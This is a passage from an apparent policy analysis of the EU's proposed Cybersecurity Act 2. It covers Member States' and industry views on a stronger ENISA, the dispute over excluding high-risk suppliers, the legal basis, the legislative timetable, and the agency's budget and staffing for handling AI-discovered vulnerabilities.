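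According to *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, ENISA would issue early alerts about threats, maintain collections of threat intelligence and provide services for managing vulnerabilities. It would also pilot the Cybersecurity Skills Academy and set up EU-wide schemes to certify people's skills. Certification schemes for products and services would normally take no more than 12 months to develop. A new kind of scheme could cover a whole organisation's security, so a power company, for example, could use one certificate to help show that it complies with NIS2.

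The new tasks would give some of the plan's requests a clearer legal basis. For example, a duty to provide vulnerability services would support the work on flaws found by AI better than general wording about guidance. But the proposal predates Mythos, and the summary mentions AI only as a factor changing threats and defences. The Parliament and the Council are still negotiating the text and could add an explicit basis for the testing platform and for sharing results with the AI Office.

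#### Member States' doubts about a stronger ENISA

Governments broadly support a stronger ENISA but disagree about how far it should take part in operations. The Council of the European Union recorded in May that they wanted more explanation of the early alerts, a proposed helpdesk for ransomware victims and ENISA's role in the CSIRTs Network. In a ministerial debate on 9 June, Hungary, Finland, Estonia and others insisted that ENISA should above all support Member States, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

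Member states' caution is understandable, because an alert about a flaw in a country's power grid can warn its neighbours but also reveal the weakness to its enemies. But a national team may see only a small part of an attack that crosses several borders. If five countries each noticed one hijacked router, ENISA would be better placed than any of them to recognise a single campaign. The law could let ENISA issue alerts quickly while allowing the affected country to withhold details that would expose its systems.

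Businesses have also asked for changes. DIGITALEUROPE's *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026) supports ENISA as a trusted coordination hub and says the agency should assess the impact of all relevant EU laws. It also says ENISA should work within existing standardisation processes instead of writing parallel technical specifications.

#### The dispute over high-risk suppliers

In the most controversial part of the proposal, which has little to do with ENISA, the Commission wanted the power to designate countries as cybersecurity risks. The EU could then have treated suppliers with ties to those countries as high-risk and excluded them from essential infrastructure. The rule named no country, but most observers expected it to affect mainly China and companies such as Huawei.

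In the June debate, Sweden supported binding EU rules because the 5G Toolbox, a more voluntary approach to mobile network security, had produced different results in different countries. Spain and Estonia wanted Member States to help define the risks. France asked for proportionate measures based on a joint assessment, and Finland welcomed the freedom to go further than the EU's rules.

Governments also questioned the Commission's 36-month deadline for mobile operators to remove risky suppliers' equipment. They proposed a more flexible deadline that would depend on the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

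By 30 November the governments had reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries (Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026)). They feared economic retaliation from China, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU could still ban or remove equipment from individual companies. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change, but Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the Parliament, criticised it and suggested it could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence.

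This was the latest known position among the governments in early December. It was unclear whether the Council had also adopted a formal mandate to negotiate with the Parliament. Removing the most disputed power should make it easier for the Council to agree, but Groothuis's reaction suggests that some members of the Parliament may try to restore that power.

The dispute matters for the action plan because the rules on suppliers and ENISA's new mandate are in the same regulation. If the Parliament and the Council cannot agree about Huawei, ENISA will not get its new tasks.

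Several Member States asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal has the right legal basis. The Commission relies on Article 114 of the Treaty, which allows laws that improve the internal market. The United Kingdom challenged the use of that article's predecessor to create ENISA, but the Court of Justice upheld it in 2006. The proposal's rules on suppliers are probably easier to challenge than ENISA's mandate, because they come closer to national security.

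#### The timetable

The Parliament's industry committee was due to vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March, according to the provisional timetable in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026). The Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a common text, so ENISA is unlikely to have its new mandate before the middle of 2027, even if both dates hold.

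### Whether ENISA has the resources

The Commission estimates ENISA's budget under the proposal at €341 million for 2028 to 2034, or about €49 million a year. According to the European Parliament, this is 81.5% more than in 2025, which implies a 2025 budget of about €27 million. If the figures include inflation and prices rise by 2% a year, the real increase by 2031 would be about 60%.

ENISA's future funding is uncertain because the EU still has to agree on its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and ENISA would have to raise part of its income from fees, for instance for testing tools and maintaining certification schemes. Member States asked for more detail on these fees.

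The Commission also promises more staff, but the Parliament's summary gives no headcount. The clearest number in the negotiations is two seconded national experts from each Member State, 54 in total. Several governments questioned the cost. A small country might have only a few people who can analyse an AI-written exploit, and sending two of them to ENISA could leave its own response team short. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, wants any new tasks to come with adequate resources, specialist staff and a mandatory workforce plan, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

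The action plan contains no budget for ENISA's tasks, so the agency must rely mostly on its existing resources until at least 2028. It can probably still deliver modest versions of three tasks without the new law. Writing guidance and commenting on the Blueprint require only a few experts for a limited time. Participants bear most of the testing platform's cost, and the platform can use existing cyber ranges.

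The open-source campaign is harder to run on a small budget. Sponsors would pay for the repairs, but ENISA would have to choose the critical components, vet the sponsors and keep its catalogue of AI services up to date. ENISA might manage a pilot with ten projects, but a campaign covering several hundred would need a permanent team.

Vulnerability management depends most on resources that ENISA does not yet have. One company registered 500 flaws a day with the newest AI tools. If each flaw took ten minutes to check, that would be about 83 hours of work a day, or 11 full-time analysts for that company alone. Automation could do much of the checking, but ENISA would first have to build or buy the tools, and somebody would still have to review the doubtful cases.

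The Commission could fund the vulnerability database or the open-source pilot from existing programmes without waiting for the Cybersecurity Act 2. It already pays ENISA separately to run the Cybersecurity Reserve, and it could use a similar agreement for this work. ENISA would get the money sooner, but it would find it harder to hire permanent specialists with temporary funding.
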